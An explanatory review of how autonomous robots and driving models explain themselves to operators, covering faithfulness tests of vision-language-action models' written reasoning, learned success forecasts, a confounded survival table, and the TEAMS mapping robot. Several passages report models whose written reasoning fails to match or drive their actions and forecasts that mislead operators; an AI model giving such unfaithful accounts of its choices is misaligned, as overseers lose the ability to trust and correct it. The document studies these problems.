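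In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) had an expert watch videos of an underwater vehicle's missions and explain its behaviour aloud, then turned the comments into a tree of possible reasons. If an operator asked why the vehicle was spiralling up, the answer might be that it was getting a GPS fix or moving to a safe depth, each with medium confidence. This method works with any kind of software, but the reasons are only as good as the expert's understanding of the vehicle. The 21 people who tried it, all of whom worked with such vehicles, felt they understood most when they got several short reasons, but the researchers did not test whether they had understood correctly.

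### Robots that write before they act

Some newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Several of these models write out their reasoning first. This could help an operator, since the text is easy to read and appears before the robot moves. But the text may not match what the robot then does, a problem that *Do What You Say* (2025) calls a faithfulness gap.

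Researchers can test whether a robot's written reasoning affects its actions by interfering with the text. *Fast ECoT* (2025) makes the robot act after only part of its reasoning. If it moves the same way without the last few steps, those steps probably made no difference.

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. It takes in images from two cameras, writes a short text about the scene and what to do next, and produces ten small movements before starting again. About 81% of the texts included an intention to grasp or release something. After these texts, the fingers moved in the stated direction 9.0% of the time, moved in the opposite direction 14.9% of the time, and moved no more than 2 mm the other 76.1% of the time. Many of the cases with little movement may be harmless, since a gripper that already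 holds a bowl has no need to close further, but movements in the opposite direction are harder to excuse.

Karnik and colleagues also replaced the text. On the same 100 tasks, the arm succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. These differences could easily be due to chance, and the test could have missed a real effect of up to about ten points. However, *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports that correct text helped the same model a great deal when its instruction was wrong, so the text may matter mainly when the camera images do not reveal the goal.

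The driving model Alpamayo 1.5 responded more sensibly. In one scene, it was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but its text gave the green light for traffic going straight as a reason to accelerate. When Karnik and colleagues substituted a correct text, the model braked. On 300 difficult simulated drives, steering the text towards correct reasoning reduced the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%.

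In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) changed the meaning of the text in four driving models while keeping the camera images the same. They measured how far the planned path moved, subtracted the effect of rewording the text without changing its meaning, and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. They also checked whether a model that wrote "left" or "right" planned a path that ended on that side.

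| Model | Largest effect of changing the meaning, as a share of the effect of blanking the cameras | Path ended on the stated side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ORION | 4% | Too few cases |
| AutoVLA | 10% | 253 of 276 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 19% | 71 of 155 |

Blanking the cameras is a harsh comparison, since a car ought to depend mostly on its cameras. The Alpamayo models did no better than chance on direction. This test may be a little unfair to them, because a car that nudges left on a road that bends right can still end up on the right.

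AutoVLA's text explanations nearly always matched its path, but changing their meaning hardly changed the path. An operator who watched this model for a week would probably come to trust its explanations, despite having little evidence that they affected how the car drove.

ORION is a more extreme case. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that ORION's text matched its changes of speed more consistently than Alpamayo's did. They then took a text that had accompanied braking and inserted it at every step of a drive on an empty road. ORION planned to travel less far at 81.9% of steps, and at 81.4% when the words were randomly shuffled. Repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect of the original text. With Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, inserting text about a car that wasn't there made the vehicle travel 20 metres less in about six seconds, though the effect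 is probably exaggerated because the simulator was unfamiliar to Alpamayo. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) also reports that wrong reasoning strongly affects decisions when a model writes it before acting.

These edits test whether the text caused the action, which is slightly different from testing whether the stated reason caused it. A fire commander's spoken reason can be true even though saying it aloud did not cause the order. Testing the reason itself requires changing the scene. Manalu and colleagues erased objects that the models had mentioned, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images. The new text never referred to the missing object as if it were still there, but the new path did not always follow the new text. A brigade could run a similar test in simulation by lowering the heat reading and seeing whether the robot lets the crew in.

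Better training may help. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves a robot's performance from reasoning that reflects how it chose. They compared two versions of an Alpamayo model on 200 driving scenes, and found that further training often improved the planned path even where the text stayed much the same or got worse. They then trained a driving model to pass five consistency checks. For a fire robot, the checks would look like this:

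- The description of the room matches the camera images.
- The justification follows from the description.
- The decision follows from the justification.
- The robot's action carries out the decision.
- The action also fits the justification.

The trained model responded more to rare changes in the scene than a leading model did. Foutter and colleagues show that a fully faithful text would pass every check if the judge were perfect. But a text that passes every check can still be a rationalisation, because the model may have chosen its action in some other way.

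For now, it seems safer to let an explicit rule decide whether people enter a burning room, and to take the robot's reasons from that rule. A language model could still help the robot recognise objects or phrase the message.

### Forecasts learned from experience

To forecast consequences, a robot needs a model of the building and the people in it as well as of its own decisions. The shopping robot has a simple one, a simulated copy of the shop in which its software works out the alternative plan. A causal model like Love and colleagues' could also produce forecasts if someone added how heat affects a victim and how long a rescue takes. If nobody can write all this down, the robot can learn from past attempts.

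In *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich used this approach for a simulated robot that arranges blocks on a table. Its software assumes, for example, that the robot can grip the blocks. Small programs check these assumptions as the robot works, and a learned model converts the results into a probability that the robot will complete the task. At one point the robot displayed a success probability of about 5%, along with a message that it would have been 75% if the blocks had been grippable. Soon afterwards the blocks became grippable, and the forecast rose to about 75%.

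The researchers trained the model on 47 attempts and tested it on 19 others, where its probabilities were off by 8.6 percentage points on average. This is encouraging, but 19 attempts are very few, and the errors could still be large in particular situations.

The forecast also covers only success and failure. If a designer trained a fire robot in the same way to predict whether a crew would bring a victim out, a rescue would count as a success even if a firefighter suffered severe burns. The operator would see a high probability of success and no mention of the risk of burns. The 2025 firefighting experiment avoided such omissions only because its researchers wrote the consequences by hand.

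### How an accurate-looking forecast can prevent an intervention

Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, review robot explanations using Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's distinction between seeing that two things go together and knowing what will happen if someone acts. A forecast learned from records can treat a correlation as the effect of an action. Suppose a fire robot learned from these 200 invented cases.

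| Victims | Survived when the crew went in | Survived when the crew stayed out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critically injured | 40 of 80 (50%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Mildly injured | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| All | 59 of 100 (59%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |

If the cases were otherwise alike, going in helped both groups. But crews went in mostly for critically injured victims, who were more likely to die either way, so going in looks harmful in the totals. A robot that ignored the injuries would forecast 59% survival if the crew goes in and 76% if it stays out. Both figures match the records exactly, so the robot would pass a test of average accuracy like the one Cao and colleagues used.

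In the burning building, the robot is about to keep the firefighters out. The victim is critically injured and has a 20% chance of survival if the crew stays out and 50% if it goes in. But the operator now sees 76% for staying out and 59% for going in, so staying out seems better for both the victim and the crew, and there is no apparent reason to intervene. The vaguer message that the victim may die would at least have left the operator wondering.

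The robot's choice and its forecast may also come from the same model. If so, an error behind the choice will also distort the forecast and mislead the operator, who will see no disagreement between the two that could raise suspicion.

A designer can also steer the operator with correct forecasts. If the display covers only the next five minutes, it will include burns to the firefighters but leave out a victim who would die after ten, and the operator might never learn that someone chose the five-minute limit.

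Forecasts are harder to check than reasons. The crew can check a heat reading on the spot, but they can't know whether a forecast was right until after the decision has been made. Showing where the forecast's number comes from would therefore help. "Of 20 critically injured victims whom crews did not go in for, 4 survived" is longer than "76%", but it lets the operator see that the forecast concerns the right kind of victim and rests on only 20 cases.

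### TEAMS, a mapping robot that shows its reasons

Verhagen and colleagues built TEAMS (Transparent and Explainable Autonomy for Mapping and Searching), one of the few systems that explain a physical robot's choices to a firefighting operator while the robot works. Firefighters told them that steering was the hardest part of using a robot, but that they wanted to keep active control. TEAMS therefore proposes three nearby destinations, the operator picks one, and the robot drives there by itself, mapping the area and avoiding obstacles.

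The operator marks victims, doors and obstacles on a map. For each spot within range, the robot calculates how long it would take to get there, how cluttered the path is, and how far the spot is from each marked object. It classes each value as low, medium or high and applies 22 rules based on what the firefighters said. For example, a spot that the robot can reach quickly and that is close to both a door and a victim gets a very high attraction score. The robot proposes the three spots with the highest scores.

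The map shows these scores, and a chart compares the inputs for the three best and three worst spots. The robot used these same inputs, so the display is faithful in a way that a language model's text may not be. But it does not show which rules decided the result, so an operator who disagrees with a proposal still has to guess how the robot combined the inputs.

Four people without firefighting experience tried both TEAMS and joystick steering. They used a small robot in a mock building made of moving boxes, with waste bins as victims and a blurred camera to imitate smoke.

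| Median result | TEAMS | Joystick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes | 0.5 | 3 |
| Rooms explored | 37.5% | 87.5% |
| Victims found | 33% | 75% |

All four said TEAMS was easier to control, and most found the joystick frustrating. But they found fewer than half as many victims with TEAMS, which would be a serious drawback in a real fire. Practice might narrow the gap, since most said TEAMS took longer to learn, and four people are too few to settle the matter.

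Another 26 non-experts only watched videos of the two systems, and they preferred the joystick. (The published average preference has the wrong sign for this on the scale as described, but the workload and usability ratings also favour the joystick.) They judged the operator's workload to be higher with TEAMS, at 50 out of 100 against 39, and its usability to be lower, at 47 against 65. Their trust in the two robots did not differ significantly. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that videos are a poor substitute for working with a robot, because viewers do not experience how hard the steering is. If they are right, several of the earlier experiments on explanations are also weaker evidence, because their participants only watched a robot fail. But the TEAMS video was also about two-thirds longer for the same half of the building, which may have made the system look laborious.

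Only one firefighting expert evaluated the system, also from the videos. He had steered such robots remotely and thought TEAMS would reduce the operator's workload. He also wanted the option of full manual control, because three proposals would not always be enough. He wanted the rules to be changeable for each mission, since a crew might sometimes want to map the whole building before turning to the victims.

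Two of the four people who used TEAMS said they hardly looked at the chart. Verhagen and colleagues did not test the system without its explanations, so nobody knows whether the explanations contributed anything. The robot waited for the operators to choose every destination, so they had no robot decisions to overrule.

TEAMS also makes no forecasts, such as how the fire will spread or where a victim will move, so it cannot warn an operator that a route will soon be impassable. Verhagen and colleagues suggest adding such predictions, which would require more computing. They have not yet tried TEAMS on one of the brigade's own robots.
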